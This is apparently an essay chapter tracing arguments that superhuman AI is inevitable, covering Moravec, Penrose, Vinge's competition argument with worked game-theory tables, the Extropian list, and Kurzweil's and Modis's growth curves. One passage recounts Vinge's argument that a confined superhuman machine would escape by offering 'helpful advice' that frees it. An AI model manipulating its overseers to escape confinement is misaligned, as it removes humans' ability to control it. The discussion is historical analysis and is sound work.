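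Moravec's predictions about techniques were more accurate than his predictions about products. Researchers now routinely train robots by reward and in simulation, as he expected. But he was wrong about the order in which abilities would develop. He thought robots would gain reasoning last, in the 2030s, once they had learned enough about the physical world to reason about it. Language models instead learned a good deal of common sense from text, without bodies, and by 2025 they could discuss cooking a dish such as Stroganoff far better than any robot could do it.

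In 1991 Moravec observed that computers could play chess at grandmaster level, while robots could barely find and move the pieces. He explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made them extremely good at it. People have reasoned abstractly for perhaps a hundred thousand years and aren't very good at it, but they hadn't noticed because they had no competition. He compared growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines learned to converse sooner than he expected, but they still can't do most kitchen tasks.

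### Who does the selecting

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec argued that people have two kinds of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other by example, language and books. He held that the cultural kind evolves much faster and already contains far more information, and that once machines could think, culture could continue without human bodies. He called such machines the "children of our minds". Brad Leithauser, reviewing *Mind Children* for The New Yorker in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), read Moravec as redrawing the tree of life from the roots.

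Moravec had prominent allies. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist who had founded a NASA research institute, argued in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) that computers would become a new form of intelligent life and outgrow their makers. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin ranked the appearance of artificial intelligence with the origins of the universe and of life. In 1980 he offered a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat the world chess champion, and Deep Blue's builders won it.

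Moravec argued that intelligent machines would outcompete people because they cost less to produce and maintain, don't tire, and could operate in space. He expected societies with more machines per person to expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero.

These advantages are real, but they mostly benefit an employer. As with Butler's clocks, buyers and designers do the selecting, so the fittest machine is usually the one that serves its owner best. Wheat is likewise a very successful plant, though it depends completely on farmers. A ratio near zero doesn't mean that machines are in charge either. The world already has more electric motors than people, and Moravec said in 1978 that humans wouldn't necessarily become fewer.

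The machines' greater fitness would threaten humans only if the machines did the buying and designing themselves or spread without anyone's permission. Computer viruses, which Moravec discussed in *Mind Children*, already spread this way. He also imagined robot factories in the asteroids that would build more robot factories. By 1999 he was predicting companies with no human employees or investors, although he still expected humans to play a pivotal part in writing the laws that governed these companies. In each case somebody first has to give the machines money, factories or legal rights. Moravec's evolutionary argument shows why people who do this might grow rich, but not that anyone will do it.

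### The survival argument

In 1978 Moravec considered the objection that, if machines threaten to replace us, any sane human would try to delay them as long as possible. He gave two reasons against doing so. A country that halted technical development alone would soon fall to Soviet arms or to its trading partners' economic success. If the whole human race halted, by what he called an "evil and unlikely miracle", it would almost certainly be wiped out eventually by a virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun, whereas a larger and more capable civilisation could detect such dangers and deal with them. lukeprog quotes the version of this argument in *Mind Children*, where Moravec says that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable".

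Moravec was right that a civilisation can hope to last indefinitely only if it keeps getting safer. If the risk of extinction is 10% every century, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 35%, and the chance of lasting five thousand is about 0.5%. But if growth halves the risk each century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

The dangers Moravec listed don't show that anyone needs to hurry to build superhuman machines. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in a hundred million years, so a century's delay adds a risk of about one in a million. People can also deal with some of these dangers without such machines. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Moravec also left the machines off his list, although he had just said that they threaten our existence.

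Moravec argued that "our culture" would survive, carried on by machines. He thought people should be happy with that, since they die anyway and live on only through their children and culture. This does not satisfy anyone who wants humans themselves to survive. (The dispute over whether to welcome such successors came to a head in the 1990s.) Moravec's alternative, for those he called the egomaniacs among us, was to move human minds into computers. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci later interpreted such promises as religious.

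Even if the argument worked, it would show that people ought to build intelligent machines, as Good had urged in 1965, not that they will. Only the remark about the Soviets is relevant to whether they will, and it repeats Cade's argument from rivalry.

### Penrose and the replies

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He conceded a surprising amount. If thinking is only computation, he wrote, then it is our "virtually inevitable fate" that computers will become our masters. He needn't have gone so far, since people could still decline to build them. His complaint was that Moravec took the premise about thinking for granted, and he distinguished three positions:

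- The brain is a computer, and anything that runs the right computation is conscious.
- A computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. This was Searle's view.
- Conscious thinking involves something that no computer can imitate, so no program will ever match it.

Penrose pointed out that if Searle was right, Moravec's timetable might hold and unconscious robots would rule the planet. But Penrose himself took the third position. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician isn't just following those rules. He concluded that human thought must depend on something else, since a computer only follows rules. Penrose (1990) suggested that this might lie in a part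 of physics nobody yet understood.

The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician cannot check this for rules as complicated as those of a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, traced the argument's failure to the assumption that we can know our own reasoning is sound. People make mistakes in mathematics, and a computer can make them too. McCarthy (1990) complained that Penrose had ignored forty years of AI research.

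Penrose's smaller objections were often better. Moravec had described a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain piece by piece with a simulation, while the patient checks that nothing feels different. Penrose answered that awareness might fade too gradually for the patient to notice. He also thought "equivalence" was the wrong word, because a computer that could do everything a spider does would be far better than a spider at other things, such as arithmetic. He was right, but this gives people more reason to worry, since a machine that matched humans at everything would surpass them at many things.

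As Penrose complained, Moravec didn't answer Searle's view in the book. He answered it later, in his *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, where he called the Chinese room absurd because the man inside might need 50,000 years of work for each second of intelligent conversation. This slowness may explain why people find it hard to imagine the room understanding anything, but it doesn't prove that the room does.

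In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec did say what would show that he was wrong. If brains have some ability that computers lack, he wrote, people will eventually find skills that robots can't master even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. The computer scientist Radford Neal (1990) had described a clearer test in an online discussion of Penrose's views. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can solve every case of certain problems. If Penrose could reliably answer such cases, however hard, it would be reasonable to conclude that his brain was doing something no computer can.

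Nobody has shown such an ability. By 2026 cheap computers have about the speed Moravec thought necessary, though not the memory, and robots still can't do many things that a child can, such as folding laundry. Penrose had instead expected machines to fall short in mathematical insight, where they now do rather well.

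## 1983 to 2007: Vinge and the argument from competition

Moravec mentioned the Soviets only briefly. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, made rivalry his main reason for thinking that nobody could prevent superhuman machines. Cade had argued much the same in 1966, but Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with setting the pattern that later writers followed.

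### From *Omni* to NASA

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He turned the idea into a 900-word opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would be as impenetrable to them as the centre of a black hole. He had met this problem as a novelist, and wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

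Fisher and Severini identify this as the first published statement that the singularity is inevitable. Vinge gave little support for the claim. He wrote that nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about, and that this was "not important". People can know that they will die without knowing how, because billions of others have died before them, but there had been no earlier singularities to support Vinge's prediction.

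He made a fuller case in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA and an Ohio research institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might "awake" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
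- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge thought that having four routes to superhuman intelligence was a reason for confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an even chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 94%. But Vinge also said that the first three depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 75%.

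The last two routes lead to cleverer people, so they count as machine succession only under a broad definition. Vinge called them "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wasn't sure they were safer. In a revised version for the *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he worried about creating "a rather sinister elite" and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

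Vinge proposed letting mixed teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments. Kasparov tried this in a 1998 match, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little, which suggests that amplified humans might not stay ahead for long in other fields either.

Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

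### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge based the date on a trend, but his claim that nobody could prevent the singularity rested on competition. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He argued that the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws or customs against it only ensure that someone else gets it first. He mentioned that novelists had imagined such laws. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), for example, humanity has outlawed thinking machines.

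Vinge's argument assumes only that rivals want an advantage and can't rely on each other to give it up. It needs no law of nature. Butler and Moravec each assumed that selection would favour machines, and Adams assumed that a curve would keep rising. Vinge's argument also gives a reason for the hardware trend to continue, since a firm or an army has to keep buying better computers if its competitors do. Fisher and Severini would add a "competition explosion" to the other explosions that philosophers discuss in connection with the singularity.

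Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to make the machines safe. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines or build rules into them, and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge answered that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without such rules.

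Vinge thought physical confinement was hopeless too. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Like the prisoner, the machine would have plenty of time to plan, but it would still need somebody to take its advice. Competition makes that likely, because an owner who ignores the machine's advice gains nothing from having the machine.

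The argument about bans generalizes rather quickly from one government to all of them. A ban in one country leaves the others free to continue development. If every government wanted the ban, only violators would continue, and it would matter how easily they could cheat and how much they expected to gain.

### A two-player example

Vinge gave no figures, so these are invented to illustrate his argument. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a superhuman machine. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

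| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Building is always the better choice for A. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building instead of 3, and if B builds, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs Vinge is right, and a country that forbids itself to build the machine only lets its rival get 4.

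These payoffs leave out the deadly fear, however. Suppose that if anybody builds, there is a probability *p* that the machine ruins both countries, which costs them each 10. A country that builds alone now gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 4 − 14*p*. This beats the 3 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7%. If *p* is 20%, the average payoffs are as follows:

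| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 1.2 |
| A builds | A gets 1.2, B gets −2 | A gets −1.2, B gets −1.2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A should too, because a payoff of 3 is better than 1.2. If A expects B to build, A should build, because B has already put them both in danger and A may as well share the benefits. Mutual restraint is therefore stable as long as the two sides trust each other, and a race is stable if they don't.

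A doesn't have to trust B completely. With these numbers, A should restrain itself if it thinks the probability that B will do so is above (1 − *p*)/13*p*.

| Risk that building ruins both | How likely B's restraint must be for A to restrain |
|---|---|
| 5% | A should build even if B is certain to restrain |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The more dangerous the machine, the less the two countries need to trust each other to refrain from building it. In this example, they can avoid an otherwise unavoidable race if they fear the machine enough, whereas Vinge thought that even deadly fear in every government would make no difference.

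The example also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project separately has a probability *p* of ruining both countries, and B has already started a race, A should join it only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, each country does best to hold back regardless of what the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

Vinge could fairly answer that real governments won't agree about the risk. A country that puts it at 2% will build the machine. A rival that thinks the risk is higher will see this and build one too, unless a second project would add much danger. Universal restraint also becomes less likely as more countries or firms become able to build the machine. If twenty of them could, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that they all hold back is only about 36%.

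A government can replace some of this trust with inspections, provided there is something to inspect. A project that needs an enormous data centre is hard to hide, while one that runs on ordinary computers could be anywhere. Vinge's route through computer networks is harder still to police, because people would buy the parts for other reasons and nobody would ever decide to build a superhuman machine. (Whether countries have managed to hold back from other dangerous technologies became an important question in the debates after 2000.)

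### Vinge's doubts

Vinge took the condition "If the technological Singularity can happen" seriously. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most of the participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people had thought. If so, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. At one doubling every 18 months, closing that gap would take about fifty years.

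Vinge thought that in this case the curve would level off first, in the early 2000s, because engineers would not be able to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he allowed that some kinds of hardware might keep improving after others had stopped. Something like this was already happening. At about that time, processor clock speeds stopped climbing, mainly because chips were getting too hot, but total computing power kept growing as manufacturers put more processors on each chip.

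Vinge also left people some influence over how the singularity would go. Right after calling it inevitable, he wrote that "we are the initiators" and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, so people are free to establish the "initial conditions". This is a significant concession, because it means that human survival may depend on what people do beforehand. It is also hard to reconcile with his belief that nobody can understand the world after the singularity, since people need some idea of where a starting point leads to choose a good one. Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

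The programmer Hal Finney suggested a way round this in a debate on the Extropians email list (1998). He wrote that a butterfly has no idea what humans are thinking but keeps away from large animals, which works reasonably well with humans. People might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about minds far beyond theirs. He may be right, but butterflies evolved their caution over millions of years of encounters with large animals, and people have never encountered superhuman machines.

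In the same debate Vinge restated his position much more cautiously, saying that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for a few more years. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff among huge numbers of small networked processors. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complicated software.

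Vinge (2007) developed that possibility in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. He describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop asking for faster hardware because nobody can make proper use of it, so manufacturers slow down even though they haven't reached any physical limit. In this scenario, nerds in old people's homes in 2040 wonder why the singularity never happened.

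He then sketched three versions of the long-term future. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which could destroy civilisation in an afternoon. In the second, the population gently declines and everybody enjoys a high standard of living. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and he feared this was much more plausible than the second. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe.

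In these futures, nobody who knows how to build a superhuman machine decides against it. Vinge had doubts about the software, the hardware and the neurons, but he apparently never doubted that competition would drive people to build such machines. But his account of the failed dreams shows that the work could stop if customers lost interest.

### The thirty-year forecast

Vinge predicted in the abstract of his 1993 paper that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ran out at the end of March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. That model could pass many professional examinations, but it made elementary mistakes and couldn't carry out a long piece of work by itself. Nobody had a superhuman machine or a proven way to make one, so on a plain reading the forecast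 was wrong.

The range of 2005 to 2030 is a fairer test of Vinge's forecast than the 2023 date because it refers to the event itself. For 2023 he promised only the means. A defender could say that the necessary methods and computers may already have existed by then without anyone knowing it, but a forecast that can come true unnoticed isn't very useful.

That range ends in about four years. As of October 2026, AI systems can do research-level mathematics and write much of the software at the companies that develop them, which is at least a partial version of the loop that Good described. People still decide what those companies work on and are still better at many long, open-ended projects and at most physical work. The event hasn't happened, but 2030 looks like a much more reasonable outer limit than it did when Vinge gave his talk in 2007. He died in March 2024.

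Vinge's forecast was much more accurate than Simon's, partly because he expected the software to be difficult. He predicted "lots of false starts", and thought that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. The enormous computing power used to train GPT-4 fits this well, whether or not such systems are aware of anything. He also guessed that the breakthrough might surprise the researchers, who would think they were just adjusting some parameters.

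If somebody builds a superhuman machine by 2030, that would show that Vinge was right about the date, but not that a ban was bound to fail, particularly if nobody had seriously tried one.

### The Extropian mailing list

Some of Vinge's keenest readers belonged to an email list run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian group that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Its members included Drexler, Hanson, Minsky, Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The list's archive contains about 256,000 messages.

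In September 1998 Hanson tried to focus the Extropians email list on exactly what Vinge was claiming. He had most trouble with the speed of the predicted growth. The closest thing he had found to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in an online essay by Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19. In the essay, computers as clever as humans take over improving computers, and each doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, their speed becomes infinite within four years. The fastest version of Good's explosion uses the same arithmetic.

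Hanson replied that past hardware progress didn't fit this argument. If the pace of improvement depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, hardware should have improved faster as the human population tripled after 1930, but its doubling times hadn't changed with the population. If the pace depended on the thinking devoted to computer design, doubling the number of designers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't think anybody would expect that.

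Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. But he kept the conclusion. He wrote that "we passed the point of no return in 1996," and thought he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

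He meant that humanity already had enough computing power, even if no other field made further progress. He was claiming that the outcome was possible, but the phrase makes it sound as if nobody could stop it.

Vinge's contribution disappointed Hanson, who decided that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Bostrom also took part in the discussion, and Vinge commented on his scenario of copying human minds into computers.

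Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Its aim was at first to build a superhuman machine and later to work out how to make one safe. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became an early academic centre for research on the dangers of such machines.

In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces much of the present debate about AI risk to the list. Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that Silicon Valley later gave millions to organisations that "grew out of our movement". More has an obvious interest in claiming this influence, and people with such unusual interests would probably have found each other elsewhere online. Still, the posts show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were discussing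 Vinge's idea with Vinge himself before either had an institute.

Hanson later published fifteen posts from the 1998 debate. The participants argue about how fast the change will be, whether humans will understand what comes after it, and whether large companies are already a kind of superhuman mind. Nobody asks whether people could decide not to build the machines. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky, More and two other old members have since met online to debate the future of AI again. By then Yudkowsky was campaigning for an international ban on building superhuman machines.

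## Since 1990: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil also subscribed to the Extropian list, but his argument relied much less on rivalry than Vinge's did. He thought computing had grown so steadily for so long that its growth amounted to a law, and that superhuman machines would follow from it. He had come to the subject as an inventor, and his products included a machine that read print aloud to blind people. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that studying trends helped him "catch the wave at the right time", and that he then became interested in them for their own sake.

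He developed the law over fifteen years:

- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) extrapolated several trends and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave the law its name. As the order in an evolutionary process grows exponentially, Kurzweil wrote, the time between important events gets exponentially shorter.
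- An essay of 2001 added equations.
- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularised his two best-known dates. He expects a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) bases the law on feedback. Each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further.

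Kurzweil accepted that no single technology can improve exponentially forever. In his account, each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. People then switch to another technology with higher limits, so exponential growth continues across the series. He counted five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

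The five technologies involve only four handovers from one to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of further successes from a short run of them, gives a 5/6 chance that the next handover will succeed and a 5/8 chance that the next three all will. These odds are good, but too low to support a law of nature.

Kurzweil also cites how little historical events disturbed the curve. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he calls it an "inexorable progression" that shows no trace of the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. But nobody in those years was trying to stop computing. Governments funded a good deal of it because of the Second World War and the Cold War, and codebreakers and artillery officers were among the first customers for electronic computers. So although the trend continued through these events, it might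 not continue if people decided to end it.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model of 2001 has four quantities:

- V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- N is the amount people spend on computation.
- t is time.

C₁, C₂ and so on are constants. Leaving out spending to begin with, he assumes:

V = C₁W

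W = C₂ ∫ V dt, from 0 to t

In words, computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of computers. Combining the two gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. This feedback produces the exponential. The solution is W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge people start with and e is about 2.718. (The 2001 essay leaves out W₀. Taken literally, its integral starts with no knowledge at all, and a world with none would never acquire any.)

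Kurzweil then adds spending, which he assumes is growing exponentially as well:

N = C₄^(C₅t)

W = C₂ ∫ N V dt, from 0 to t

Now dW/dt = C₁C₂NW, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N, which is proportional to spending, N. Knowledge still grows exponentially if spending is constant. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

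His algebra goes wrong at this point. The essay's last formula is V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which simplifies to a constant raised to the power of t². Under that formula the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the double exponential properly. With spending written as N = c₃e^(c₄t), where c₃ and c₄ are constants, it is:

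W = A exp[(C₁C₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Here A is a constant set by the starting knowledge, and "exp" means e raised to the power in brackets.

Kurzweil assumes that spending will grow, based on what people had done so far, but his model gives no reason why it should. If people stopped spending, N would be zero, and by his equation knowledge would stop growing. The equations therefore describe what happens if the work continues, while a law of accelerating returns would also have to explain why it must continue.

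Models of this kind are very sensitive to the assumed relation between knowledge and computing power. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, so that V = e^W in suitable units. With a steady number of human researchers, computing power then grows exponentially. If computers take over the research and knowledge grows in proportion to their power, dW/dt = e^W, and both quantities become infinite at a finite time. Kurzweil's equations include the same feedback but produce exponential growth. Both models fit a century of steady doubling, but only Moravec's has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil considered similar equations in his appendix but set them aside because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a universe with finite matter and energy.

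To make predictions, Kurzweil fitted a curve to his 49 machines. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is given by 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). On this curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2025. The curve passes Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second in 2016, more than eight years before the Nvidia card reached that speed at about the right price in 2025.

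| What Kurzweil forecast in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers match the brain by 2010 | They reached his figure in 2013 |
| Computers read and understand documents in the 2010s | Language models could do a good deal of this by about 2020 |
| $1,000 buys the capacity of a brain around 2023 | The 2025 card has 1/200 of it, or about a sixth in the crude arithmetic that neural networks can use |
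| Tiny robots in the bloodstream scan the brain by 2030 | Nobody is close as of 2026 |

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. His forecast about reading looks remarkable now, since he added that people could then have computers read all the world's literature. But he expected the software to come mostly from copying the brain's design, which is why he needed tiny robots.

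### The law applied to the universe

Kurzweil, who calls the singularity our destiny, applies the law to more than computers. In *What's Your Law?* (2004) he says that evolution works through indirection: it created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more technology. Fisher and Severini describe how the 2005 book extends the curve back to the first atoms after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence has spread from Earth and reorganised the matter of the universe for computation.

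Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so he doesn't see this as a defeat for humanity, and he writes that civilisation "will remain human". But he also expects the non-biological part of that civilisation to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100, and to need only a trivial share of that power to look after people who haven't merged. For those people, his forecast amounts to succession by machines, without even the illusion that humans could switch them off.

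The evidence for the longer curve is a list of milestones, such as the first cells, the first mammals, agriculture, printing and the computer. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, using scales on which each step is ten times the last. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present.

Lists of this kind would probably give such a line anyway, because people remember recent events in more detail. If somebody picks one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and the plot is a straight line that runs into the present. A scholar who made a list the same way in 1500 would have found history accelerating towards 1500. Henry Adams, using phases of history he chose himself, found it accelerating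 towards 1921.

Even if change is accelerating, it need not end in a sharp break with the past. The physicist Eric Chaisson measured the energy that flows each second through each gram of matter in galaxies, living things and machines, and found that it had risen over time. According to Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Chaisson accepts that superhuman intelligence may come next but sees no reason to think this step would matter more than earlier ones.

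### Why early data can't settle it

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows continuously at 50% a year. With no limit, it reaches e^(0.5t) after t years. If it instead has a ceiling of 1,000, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the share of that ceiling it has reached, it follows the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, which here is 1,000/(1 + 999e^(−0.5t)).

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
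|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 148 | 129 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 523 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 957 |

At year 6 the quantity has grown twentyfold and the curves differ by less than 2%, less than the error in most measurements of technology. By year 14 one is twice the other. A forecaster with only the first six years of data can't tell which curve they follow. Even a forecaster who is sure there is a ceiling can't tell where it is, because a ceiling of 10,000 would give almost the same figures. The forecaster needs some other argument, such as a physical limit or the number of possible customers.

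### Modis's S-curves

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to data from thirteen lists of milestones from the Big Bang onwards. He preferred the logistic curve, which implied that change was already as fast as it would ever be. In 2005 a journal asked him to review Kurzweil's book, and he decided it sounded unscientific.

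He assumes in his calculation that all the milestones are equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one, so a short gap means a large jump in complexity. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the results can be read as either the first half of a logistic curve or a series of events leading to a singularity, so the two men could reach opposite conclusions from much the same data.

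In an update to his 2002 article, Modis wrote that the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. The logistic curve instead predicted the next one for about 2033. The missing milestones were a fair point against Kurzweil, but Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the arrival of AI to 2023, ten years earlier than his own curve predicted. He now thinks complexity is near its peak. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the next comparable milestone around 2050 to 2052.

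The result depends heavily on which milestones he counts. He lists the internet in 1995 and then AI, big data and social media in 2023, a gap of 28 years. If he had added the smartphone in 2007 and the breakthrough in image recognition by neural networks in 2012, the gaps would have been 12, 5 and 11 years. His formula would then make the largest jump more than five times as big as the one he found, and the curve would look very different. He consulted Nobel laureates and other authorities to reduce this kind of subjectivity, but deciding what counts as a milestone still takes judgment.

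Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives a better reply to the claim that S-curves chain into an exponential. A chain of S-curves can itself follow a larger S-curve. On his account, the smaller curves get longer until the middle of the larger one, then shorter as it nears its ceiling. Modis therefore takes shortening product cycles as a sign of exhaustion, whereas Kurzweil takes ever faster changes of technology as a sign of acceleration. Deciding between them requires knowing how much each change improves things as well as how often changes come.

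In the same chapter Modis estimated that the technologies Kurzweil was excited about had room to grow perhaps sevenfold, or fourteenfold at most. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is about 15% above it, as at year 10 in the table. He thought a difference of that size would be noticeable. He also argued that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size.

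Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to increase less than eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor, which he mentions, had about three billion transistors in 2012. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion. He also expected American economic growth to slow steadily from 2013, but it stayed at roughly 2.5% a year over the next decade.

His forecasts of internet use were worse. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) reported that 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. He said the boom was over and that significant growth outside the rich countries was a couple of decades away. By his 2012 chapter, use outside America and Europe had already risen from 8% to 18%, and he expected it to level off at 33% in ten years. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) put worldwide use at 35%, or 2.5 billion people,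 at the end of 2012. Ten years later, about two-thirds of the world was online. Outside America and the European Union the figure was over 60%, nearly double the ceiling he had predicted.

Internet use did follow an S-curve, as Modis expected, but he misjudged its ceiling, which is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from early data. Asymco also fitted an S-curve, but assumed that everyone would eventually be online and expected saturation no earlier than 2030. Its forecast is holding up much better.

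Modis also shares more with Kurzweil than he seems to notice. He argues that society regulates itself without anyone intending it. American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades, so when Ralph Nader campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s he was only doing what somebody else would have done in his place. Modis even compares environmentalists to puppets. He denies that the singularity is coming, but human decisions matter as little to his S-curve as to Kurzweil's exponential. (The death rate has since roughly halved. Modis credits people flying instead of driving, but laws on seat belts and drink-driving surely had something to do with it.)

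### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) accepted that superhuman machines might come one day, but not by 2045. They argued that Kurzweil's laws could stop holding, and that faster hardware wouldn't be enough because somebody also had to write the software.

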